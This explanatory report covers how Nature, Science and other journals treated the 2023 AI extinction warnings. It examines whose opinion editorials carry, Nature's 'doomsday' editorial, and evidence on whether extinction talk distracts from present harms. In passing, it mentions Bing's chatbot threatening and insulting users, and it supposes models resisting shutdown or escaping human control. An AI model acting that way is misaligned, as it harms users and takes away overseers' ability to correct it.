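# Editorials in Nature, Science and other scientific journals on AI existential risk

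## The 2023 warnings and what counts as a journal's opinion

In the spring of 2023, AI researchers and technology executives warned in two public documents that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger all of humanity. Scientific journals took up the warning within weeks. *Nature*, the British weekly that covers every field of science, ran an editorial on it in June, and its American counterpart *Science* ran one by outside authors in July. Medical journals and journals of AI research also published on it. To judge these pieces, a reader needs to know what the two documents claimed and whose opinion a journal article expresses, which is less obvious than it seems.

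### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The earlier document was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter, from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014. The institute published it on 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Its central demand was that every AI laboratory stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI development could continue. The letter also asked governments for measures including new regulators, oversight of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public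 money for safety research.

The case for danger took up less room and combined several worries. The letter asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, whether people should automate even fulfilling jobs, whether to build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilization. Critics of technology had been raising the first two concerns for years. The last two are about humanity's control over its future, though the letter never uses the word "extinction". Its references are similarly mixed and include both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by critics of large language models, and *Superintelligence*, a book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines smarter than people might destroy them.

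The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when it became news on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the web version of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* later showed 31,810. The scientists who signed included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The totals deserve some caution because the institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that people had maliciously added false names early on. It also said that its staff had written the text in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Russell, that the other signatories first saw it when asked to sign, and that not all of them agreed with every part.

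The second document, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, here called the extinction statement, came out on 30 May 2023. In its single sentence, the signatories say that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), by the German broadcaster DW, pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The preamble is also more revealing for a study of journals. In it the center, a non-profit, wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The center wanted to make this easier and to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously.

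The statement's signatories had more standing in the AI industry than the pause letter's. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three laboratory heads is on the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories to the letter. This is unsurprising, since the letter, unlike the statement, asked their companies to pause some of their work. Russell, Bengio and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto signed both. Leaders of Meta, which also builds large AI models, had not signed the statement when the center announced it.

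The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, and it recommends no policy. It ranks priorities, so somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign it as comfortably as somebody who puts it at one in two. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further by placing the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War", so a reader could reject the headline and still accept the statement.

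### Existential risk, present harms and frontier AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second part covers cases in which people survive but never recover, for instance because AI systems or a small group controlling them have taken power permanently. A disaster that kills millions but leaves civilization able to rebuild does not meet the definition.

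Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do or are close to doing. Biased decisions, surveillance and misinformation are the usual examples, and the Future of Life Institute's FAQs also list the concentration of economic power, effects on workers, weaponization and environmental damage. Present harms differ from existential risk in size and timing, but the difference in available evidence matters more for a scientific journal. A researcher can audit a hiring program and count the qualified applicants it turned away. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to study, so the case for existential risk has to rest on laboratory experiments, trends in AI capabilities, and argument about where those trends lead.

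Some AI risks fall between present harms and human extinction. The Future of Life Institute's FAQs mention researchers who showed in 2022 that a model built to generate medicines could be used to generate new biochemical weapons. An attack with such a weapon might kill thousands of people without threatening the species. The organizations behind the two documents also didn't ask anyone to choose a side. The institute called the problems "not mutually exclusive challenges", and the Center for AI Safety said in its press release that it was crucial to address harms people were already suffering. These statements don't show whether attention to extinction crowds out attention to present harms in practice.

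Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The institute used "frontier" in this sense when it explained that its pause concerned only "frontier runs", the largest training efforts. GPT-4 was frontier AI in March 2023 but had long stopped being so by 2026. Arguments about existential risk mostly concern frontier systems and their successors, while much of the evidence on present harms comes from older and simpler software.

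### Whose view an article carries

When newspapers report that "*Nature* says" something about AI, they may be citing any of seven kinds of article, most of which do not express the journal's own view.

| Type of article | Who writes it | How it reaches print | Whose view it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial by the editors | Editors or other staff | Little or no outside review | The journal's if unsigned; usually the named writer's if signed |
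| Guest editorial | Outside authors | Usually by the editors' invitation | The authors' |
| Commissioned comment | Outside experts | By the editors' invitation | The authors' |
| Policy article | Usually outside researchers | Submission or invitation, sometimes with peer review | The authors' |
| Reader's letter | Any reader | Editors select; review varies | The letter writer's |
| News feature | Staff or freelance journalists | News editors assign or accept it | The people it quotes; the reporter shapes the account |
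| Research paper | Researchers | Editors select; outside experts review | The authors', as findings they must support with data or proof |

In this report "journal editorial" covers the first two rows, because journals print both under the heading "Editorial", but the two differ greatly and each journal handles the difference in its own way. Grant's *Editorials*, a survey of journal practice that *The Scientist* published around 2010, found that *Nature* and *The Lancet* still printed unsigned editorials when most major journals had given them up. Philip Campbell, then *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, told Grant that the journal had never signed its editorials in 140 years and that they represent "the voice of the publication". *The Lancet* declined to explain its policy, but an episode in the same article shows that an unsigned editorial may not even express the view of the person who drafted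 it. The journal dismissed a senior editor after she complained loudly that an unsigned editorial she had written had been substantially changed without her consent.

*Science*, by contrast, prints signed editorials by staff and guests. Its masthead, as Grant quotes it, attributed every article, including editorials, to "the individual views of the authors" and not to the journal's publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Under that policy, *Science* has no house opinion on AI or anything else, and even a signed editorial by its editor-in-chief is one influential person's view. Comparing *Nature*'s June 2023 editorial with the one in *Science* a month later therefore means comparing a journal's declared position with an argument by invited authors.

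*The BMJ*, the British medical weekly, has signed its editorials since the mid-1980s. Its former editor Richard Smith told Grant that signing let him be more honest. Editorials are usually commissioned, but the journal also considers unsolicited ones, according to an older draft of its guidance, The BMJ's *For Authors (test)*, and Clark's (2025) teaching slides, *Writing Editorials and Commentaries*. The draft guidance also bars people with relevant financial ties to industry from writing editorials, and it defines industry to include companies with a financial or reputational interest in the topic. On a plain reading, the laboratory heads who signed the extinction statement could not have written a *BMJ* editorial about it.

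The disclaimers in these journals mainly concern whether articles represent the owner's views. *The BMJ*'s guidance says that articles do not necessarily reflect the view of the British Medical Association, whose subsidiary publishes the journal. In *Independence and other things*, a signed column, Godlee (2007), then the journal's editor, stressed that the association grants the editor editorial freedom. Neither statement establishes whether the editors agree with a guest author. A few journals are clearer about whose view an editorial represents. *PLOS Medicine*'s guidance on *Other Article Types* reserves editorials for the journal's staff editors and editorial board and says that they "provide a voice for the journal".

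Signing matters because readers tend to give unsigned editorials undue authority, as the physician Caleb Alexander told Grant. The information scientist Garfield, in *Untitled and Anonymous Editorials and Other Forms of Provincialism*, complained in 1998 that everyone knows an individual wrote the anonymous comments in *Nature*. *Quantitative research assessment*, a paper on the misuse of publication metrics, notes that editors' own pieces may get very limited peer review or none, and that this is entirely legitimate. A journal's prestige rests mostly on how it screens research papers, and editorials benefit from that prestige without going through the same screening.

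Guest editorials and commissioned comments need a further qualification, because the editors choose the subject and the writer, but the writer is responsible for the argument. *The Art of the Editorial*, an editorial with advice for academics, tells invited writers to follow the editor's brief. *Nature* commissions everything in its Comment section and describes the pieces as "agenda-setting" and often provocative, according to the instructions quoted in *Gatekeepers of Reward*, a study of the ethics of editing. The study argues that editors who commission in this way are actively deciding which ideas deserve reward.

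Policy articles are closer to research. *Science* prints them in its Policy Forum, while *The BMJ*'s "analysis" papers must make a reasoned argument and treat the evidence even-handedly, and the journal normally posts the reviewers' reports on them. Letters are the furthest from research. *Letters to the editor on the Zika virus* explains that the international committee that sets standards for medical journals requires them to give readers some way to respond to published articles, but leaves the form largely to each editor. A journal may therefore print a letter attacking an editorial on AI partly because it has to let critics respond.

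### A warning printed without comment

Suppose a journal commissions an article from a respected computer scientist, who argues that AI systems may escape human control and kill everyone. If the editors print it without comment, have they endorsed that argument?

The editors have certainly judged the article worth printing, and space is scarce. *The BMJ* publishes about 7% of the 7,000 to 8,000 articles it receives each year and rejects about two thirds of submissions without sending them to outside reviewers, according to its draft guidance. If the editors commissioned the article, they also sought it out. But editors can judge an article worth printing because its author is eminent, its subject is in the news, or it will provoke useful replies, without thinking that it is true.

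Printing an opinion article is evidence that a journal's editors agree with it only if editors who agree are clearly more likely to print it than editors who don't. At a journal that tries to air disagreement, both may be about equally likely to print it. *Science*'s masthead commits the journal to "the presentation of minority or conflicting points of view", so an editor there who thought the computer scientist quite wrong would still have good reason to run the piece. The editors' silence isn't evidence of agreement either, because editors seldom say whether they agree with an opinion article. The same reasoning applies to an article by an outside author who dismisses the danger.

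Editors' choice of authors can suggest their own opinion, but only over a series of articles, not from a single one. If a journal commissioned ten warnings of extinction in three years and never a rebuttal, it would be hard to believe that it was merely hosting a debate.

Editors who do agree with a warning of catastrophe can show it more directly by signing one. Abbasi, Ali and colleagues did so in *Reducing the risks of Nuclear War*, an editorial that several journals published simultaneously. Fourteen of its nineteen authors were editors-in-chief, including those of *The BMJ*, *The Lancet*, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

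## Nature's June 2023 editorial and its argument

About four weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on AI extinction risk, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (volume 618, pages 885–886). This account is based on passages that the editorial's critics and supporters have quoted and summarized.

### What the editors wrote

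Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, attacked the editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), quoting several of its sharpest phrases. The editors likened talk of an AI apocalypse to "a magician's sleight of hand" that distracts from the real issue. They wrote that the spectre of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", unlike serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them.

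*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical assessment by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues of three objections to worrying about AI extinction, gives a fuller version of the point about firms. According to its summary, the editors thought that doomsday talk makes nations compete to develop AI. This competition profits the companies, and it also makes catastrophic conflict more likely because countries are racing to build AI-powered weapons. The editors therefore took seriously the possibility of a disastrous war fought with AI, as well as the dangers of biased software, but dismissed the story in which the machine itself is the enemy.

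The editors' other complaint was that the existential narrative lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the debate about risk and regulation, a passage quoted in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023). They said that consultations such as the summit the British government was then planning must include researchers who study AI's harms and representatives of communities that AI has harmed or is likely to harm. They also wanted governments to enforce existing laws as well as write new ones, and researchers to put risky AI projects through ethics review.

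Set out in order, the argument looks like this:

1. Talk of extinction draws attention away from the real issue, which is the harm AI does now.
2. Such talk serves technology firms, because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them.
3. It also lets a narrow group dominate the debate, so consultations must include people who study AI's harms or suffer them.
4. Narratives about existential risk are fearmongering.
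5. Therefore people should stop talking about an AI doomsday, and should discuss and contain actual risks.

The editorial's claims about attention, investment and regulation are empirical and could be checked by counting news stories, dollars and laws. Researchers have since tried to do this for the distraction claim. The demand about consultations concerns procedure and would be equally reasonable whether the chance of extinction were zero or one in ten.

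The word "fearmongering" accuses people of frightening others on purpose. The phrase "sleight of hand" also seems to accuse them of acting deliberately, and Price read it that way, but the editors may only have been describing an effect. The trick sounds deliberate in Price's quotation because he inserted the words "to draw" in square brackets. The remark about technology firms is similarly ambiguous. It literally describes who gains from the warnings, but readers could easily take it as an explanation of why people issue them.

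None of these premises states that extinction is unlikely. This is a serious omission, because they could all be true even if AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone, which would be worth talking about. The editors use the word "actual" to supply the missing premise, assuming that extinction isn't one of the actual risks. In their defence, the extinction statement didn't explain how extinction would happen, so there was little to rebut. Price replies that the burden of proof is on those who would set the danger aside, because the harm from being wrong would be enormous.

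On one reading, the editors didn't need to call extinction unlikely. If doomsday talk pushes nations into an arms race, it increases the danger it warns about, so even someone who fears extinction has a reason to keep quiet. This is a better argument than the one about fearmongering, but it depends entirely on the factual claim that such talk fuels investment and competition.

### What a speaker's interest proves

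The suspicion that AI warnings are good for business predates the editorial. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects earlier versions, many of which accused Elon Musk of raising the alarm to win the technical race or sell more products. The survey replies that Musk had donated $10 million to keeping AI beneficial two years before anyone made the accusation. The donation is weak evidence of sincerity, given how little $10 million is to Musk. After the extinction statement came out, UnHerd's *The cynical hysteria around AI* (2023) asked in its headline why technology billionaires were "pretending to be scared".

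An opinion piece in Undark makes a more careful version of the argument, one that does not assume anyone is pretending. It argues that warning about a hypothetical threat demands far less sacrifice from companies than fixing the errors, bias, surveillance and energy use in their existing products. Bristow and colleagues argue that talk of extinction also benefits companies by making their technology sound powerful, which helps with publicity, investors and recruitment, and by steering conversation away from copyright and surveillance. Media companies gain too, since frightening stories attract readers.

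Suppose all of this is right. What should a reader then conclude about the risk itself?

A reader might start out thinking there is a 2% chance that AI poses a serious danger of extinction. She believes that an expert with nothing to gain is three times as likely to sign a warning if the danger is serious as if it isn't. Seeing one such signature should raise her estimate to about 6%. If she instead sees the signature of an executive who she thinks would have signed either way for the publicity, her estimate should stay at 2%. His interest removes the value of his signature as evidence, but it gives her no reason to go below 2%. The numbers are invented, and the pattern doesn't depend on them.

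His signature would be evidence against the danger only if he were more likely to sign when the danger isn't real. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) recalls that oil companies publicly denied the link between fossil fuels and climate change although they knew better, and one might infer that a company that thought its product lethal would hide the fact. But claiming this goes much further than saying that firms benefit from talk of the danger, and it would need evidence about the particular executives.

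A financial interest also matters less when the speaker gives reasons that others can check. If an executive publishes an experiment in which a model resists being switched off, other researchers can repeat it, and his shareholding is irrelevant to the result. The extinction statement offered only the standing of the people who signed it, so the editors were entitled to ask what those people stood to gain. Even Price, who would have decision makers filter out attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, makes an exception for attacks that bear on the credibility of the advice. Questions about the executives' motives meet that test because the executives offered only their signatures.

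People's actions can be better evidence of their beliefs than the statements they sign. *Nature*'s editors could have borrowed a point from *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a critique published the day after the statement. It argued that if industry leaders believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, which they did not do.

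This is weaker evidence than it seems. An executive who thinks extinction is unlikely and some years away could sign honestly and keep building. He may also think that stopping alone would only give a competitor the lead, which is a familiar excuse but may be true. Kuipers, an expert interviewed for *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of people who signed the pause letter, thought companies were unlikely to pause, partly because they didn't trust each other to do the same.

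### Whether warnings weaken the case for regulation

The editors thought that talk of extinction weakens arguments for regulation. Other critics also suspected that such talk serves technology companies, but thought it encourages regulation. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said in the autumn of 2023 that large technology companies were lying about some AI risks to bring about strict regulation and shut down competition, VentureBeat reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind denied that his company was seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to suit itself, according to NBC Chicago.

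The same warnings supposedly serve the industry both by preventing regulation and by causing too much of it. If either outcome counts as proof of self-interest, the accusation can't be disproved, and it tells us little about the people accused. Bristow and colleagues suggest how both might be true. A company could look responsible and hurt smaller rivals by supporting burdensome rules for hypothetical future systems, while avoiding rules on the products it sells now. This claim is coherent but narrower than the one in *Nature*. On this view, the warnings weaken the case for regulating current products while strengthening the case for regulating future systems.

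Later events fit Ng's version better. By July 2026 the companies with the most money and computing power were lobbying hardest for regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Companies can lobby for rules in public while working to weaken them in private, and the Axios account doesn't show that talk of extinction led to the lobbying. Still, the editors' argument would be stronger today if it focused on who writes the rules rather than on whether there will be any.

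The claim about investment is supported by even less evidence. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the growth. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors, and the resulting rush alarmed researchers. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. By the editors' own standard, that is a reason to read the paper more sceptically, but its point about ChatGPT doesn't depend on trusting him. The paper has no test that could rule out a smaller effect, for instance on governments that came to see AI as a strategic weapon. Without better evidence of one, the argument that doomsday talk increases the danger remains a conjecture.

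Industries also have reasons to play down danger. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies typically minimized the risks of their products. In 2023 Meta released its most capable models for anyone to download, so rules against open models would have hurt it. LeCun's scepticism therefore suited Meta just as Hassabis's alarm suited his own employer. If a commercial interest were enough to dismiss a view, readers would have to dismiss both men's views.

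Critics have since made the same accusation about warnings unrelated to extinction. When Anthropic reported an AI-driven cyberattack carried out with almost no human direction, LeCun accused companies like it of using questionable studies to spread fear and obtain rules against open models, The Decoder reported. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly accused the company of a regulatory capture strategy based on "fear-mongering". The cyberattack had already happened, so it was the kind of present harm the editors wanted attention to move to, and critics could question the motives behind warnings about such harms just as easily.

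### Signatories without a stake in a firm

Many of the people who signed the extinction statement were not executives. They included more than 100 professors of AI, according to *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023). Swoboda and colleagues add that politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society groups signed too, and that many of these people don't share the executives' potential interests. The executives' interests are therefore not a reason to dismiss the other signatories. Some of those signatories may have interests of their own, since a professor may consult for an AI company, own shares in one, or depend on grants for research into the danger. Those interests are usually smaller than a chief executive's, and a critic would need to establish them case by case.

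Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known test case. When Ng made his accusation, Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, and that this did not fit the conspiracy theory, Business Insider reported. In a later podcast covered by Storyboard18, he called the story of the honest scientist who had to leave Google "a myth". He said he had left because he was 75 and could no longer program effectively, and that being able to speak more freely was a side benefit. His resignation is therefore weaker evidence of his conviction than many people assumed, but he was no longer a Google employee when he signed. He also said in the podcast that people who take a company's money can't avoid its influence, and *Nature*'s editors agree with him on that point.

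The interviews in *Why They're Worried* give some idea of why people, including academics, signed the pause letter. Many interviewees did not regard the companies as villains and blamed competitive pressure for the pace of development. Several signed to get the attention of regulators who could slow the developers down, and one hoped the letter would give cautious companies some cover. People tend to describe their own motives flatteringly, and the pause letter was a different document from the extinction statement. But the letter asked laboratories to stop their most advanced work for six months, which someone trying to help them sell that work would be unlikely to request.

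Bristow and colleagues think that academics who talk about extinction may unintentionally promote corporate interests, and LeCun told Hinton that he and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently" helping businesses that want to lock up AI research. This may well be true, but it doesn't affect whether the academics are right, just as a vaccine maker's profits don't affect whether there is an epidemic. At most, it is a reason for them to be careful about what they say and which policies they propose, and to mention present harms as well.

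### The first reactions

The day after the editorial appeared, Tyler Cowen, an economist and critic of the case for AI doom, published one of the earliest complaints about it, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution titled *Nature on AGI risk*. He wrote that the risk had been "dismissed pretty summarily, without engagement", and he also criticized the passage about a diverse list of attendees. Because Cowen disagreed with the people *Nature* was attacking, his judgment that the editorial barely engaged with their arguments deserves more weight than the same judgment from one of their allies.

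He criticized the allies almost as harshly, telling them that they had "utterly and completely lost the mainstream debate" among scientists, policymakers and diplomats, and that they should submit their arguments to peer review, with formal models, instead of relying on blogs and six-hour podcasts. He was wrong about policymakers, or at least premature. In October, Price noted that the question had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, and the British summit that the editors had mentioned later emphasized existential risk.

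Many scholars had already made much the same argument as the editors. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote in mid-May that people should recognize "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and address today's problems. On 21 June an article in The Conversation, also posted by ELLIS Alicante, urged readers to focus on AI's tangible risks and described machines more intelligent than people as even more speculative than machines that match them. Swoboda and colleagues mention two other critics from that month. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, saw the existential narrative as a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch preferred to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation and the loss of privacy.

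Price accepts that the editors were endorsing views already in circulation, and he reports that they had spoken to some of the academics who held them. Because the editors partly relied on those academics, the editorial isn't independent support for their views.

The argument continued to appear after the news that prompted it had passed. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, an opinion article in *Scientific American*, Hanna and Bender called for research and policy that keep the focus on not using AI to hurt people. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) revived the argument in response to new warnings about superintelligence, claiming that they divert the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computational power. This version is easier to defend because it leaves out the idea that frightening talk weakens all regulation.

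Critics of the editorial could point out that *Nature* itself had defended "legitimate concerns" about AI in 2016, as BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* recounts. Within a month of the editorial, Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called the dismissal irresponsible and urged the journal to reconsider. That October, *Nature* printed a letter from them titled "AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well".

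## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

*Nature*'s editors assumed that talk of an AI doomsday draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Brauner and Chan, who helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, heard this objection more often than any other. The claim is about cause and effect, so evidence could settle it, but "attention" can mean several things. The public may worry less about present harms, journalists may write less about them, funders may pay for less research on them, or lawmakers may neglect them. Any of these could happen without the others, so voters might keep worrying about biased software while their legislature spends the year on superintelligence.

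| What extinction talk supposedly does | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Lowers individuals' concern | People who hear about extinction become less worried about present harms than similar people who don't, and stay that way |
| Takes up media space | Coverage of present harms shrinks, or grows more slowly than it otherwise would have, when extinction stories surge |
| Moves research money | Funders give to extinction research what they had given, or would have given, to work on present harms |
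| Redirects lawmakers | Legislators or regulators drop, delay or weaken measures against present harms because they are busy with extinction |

Testing the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms requires a comparison with what would have happened without that talk. Interest in all aspects of AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, so a rise in attention to bias doesn't refute the claim, because that attention might have risen further without the talk of extinction. A rise in attention to extinction doesn't confirm it either.

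### The argument from limited attention

Mittelstadt and Wachter, in *No need to wait for the future*, made the claim about two weeks before the extinction statement, in response to the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. They described a recruitment program that might favour men for computing jobs because it had learned that most computer experts are men. They also noted that Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, had to ban answers written by ChatGPT because they looked human and were often wrong, and they cited an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of cooling water a day. These examples show that present harms exist, but Mittelstadt and Wachter only assert that dwelling on imagined catastrophes "diverts attention from real ethical dangers".

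Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, that making extinction a "global priority", as the statement asked, would take attention and resources from something else. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and money goes to whatever society calls a priority. Attention is also limited, and it tends to concentrate on a few issues because people take cues from each other about what matters. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, on which societies spend little because it is improbable and other problems are pressing. The comparison holds only if extinction by AI is also very improbable, which is a separate dispute.

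The essay also argues that rules written with superintelligence in mind can get in the way of other rules. Limits on the open release of AI models and training data make sense if the goal is to stop an autonomous system from escaping human control. But the same limits could make AI companies less transparent and help the largest ones become monopolies. This is the most concrete part of the case, because the policies would conflict even if everyone had unlimited time to work on both.

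However, limited attention means only that something must lose out when extinction gains attention, not that it must be a present harm of AI such as biased hiring software. Richards and colleagues expect climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration to lose out as well, and they admit that talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' attention to AI safety. If AI as a whole gains attention at the expense of migration, people working on AI's present harms could end up with more attention than before.

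They also say that the effect runs only one way. Prioritizing existential risk may impair work on known harms, they write, but "the converse is not true". Limited attention can't explain this, since an hour spent on bias is also an hour not spent on extinction. The asymmetry seems to come from another of their beliefs, that work on present harms also makes extinction less likely, while work on extinction does much less for present harms. They allow some exceptions, such as research on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems. So the disagreement is really about how far the two kinds of work overlap. (One of the four authors, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google.)

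Brauner and Chan think the overlap is large because the two problems have the same causes. One cause is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. They give the example of a healthcare algorithm that was meant to allocate care according to need but used past spending as a stand-in. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan fear that the same inability to specify goals could be fatal in a system that outperforms people at planning and persuasion. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty.

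Brauner and Chan derive four measures from this diagnosis: democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects. Audits support their argument, because auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also look for signs that a system is evading human control. Monitoring large amounts of computing power fits the argument badly, because risk profiles like those of the Dutch tax authority don't need much. Brauner and Chan concede that work on present harms and work on extinction risk sometimes differ. Their reply shows that a government could pursue both at once with many of the same tools, which weakens the case for choosing between them. Finding out whether governments, journalists and the public attended to both after the warnings of 2023 takes data.

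### Do people worry less?

The best evidence on any version of the distraction claim comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not quietly choose convenient ones afterwards.

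Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June, balancing the samples for ideology and gender. Nobody took part twice. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

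Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They later realized that this question might mix up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. The third experiment asked all three questions.

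The table shows how much the existential headlines changed ratings, in points on the scale used. The P value in brackets is the chance of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28 on 1–5 (under 0.01) | | +0.25 on 1–5 (0.01); +0.31 on 1–10 (0.25) |
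| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | +0.18 on 1–5 (under 0.01) | | +0.12 on 1–5 (0.22); +0.14 on 1–10 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | | +0.36 on 1–10 (0.37) | +0.07 on 1–10 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks | | −0.42 on 1–10 (0.051) | +0.11 on 1–10 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, so participants evidently absorbed them. If those headlines also distracted people from immediate risks, the seven figures for those risks should be negative, but only one is. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third experiment rated immediate risks well above existential ones on capability and likelihood, and about equal on impact.

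In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, and after adjustment this only just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this drop. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points, which would be a small distraction effect if real. The third experiment's figures make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely on any of its ten-point ratings of immediate harms. The paper's title is therefore a little too confident. In the text, the researchers more carefully report no *consistent* evidence of distraction. Hoes is similarly careful in the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that the long-term discussion does not "automatically"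 come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Participants answered after a single exposure to five headlines, so the experiments also don't measure the effect of reading about extinction every week for two years. By February 2024 most participants had probably heard such warnings already, and if a year of news coverage had reduced their concern about bias, five more headlines might not have reduced it further. The rating scales also didn't require a choice between risks. A respondent could give extinction and misinformation nine points each, whereas a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both. The researchers did collect some outcomes closer to a real choice, including a ranking of risks and a petition for responsible AI, but they judged the distraction hypothesis on the three ratings.

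Psychologists have studied a more general form of this idea, the "finite pool of worry", which holds that people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. The COVID-19 pandemic was a far stronger test of it than any headline. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change, which participants considered a bigger threat than COVID-19. Research on AI still needs a study like this, which questions the same people more than a year apart. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, also used the pandemic as a natural experiment. They found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry but thought that there might well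 be a finite pool of *attention*, in which case people could stop reading about a danger without coming to think it harmless.

Talk of extinction may not have gripped the public at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, write that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilization. They work for advocacy and communications organizations and want campaigners to use other messages, so they have a reason to judge this one ineffective. If they are right, though, that message is unlikely to have used up people's concern about other problems.

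Talk of extinction probably doesn't make individuals less concerned about present harms, at least among Americans and Britons who occasionally come across an alarming story. It could still have a small effect, or one that builds up over years.

### Space in the news

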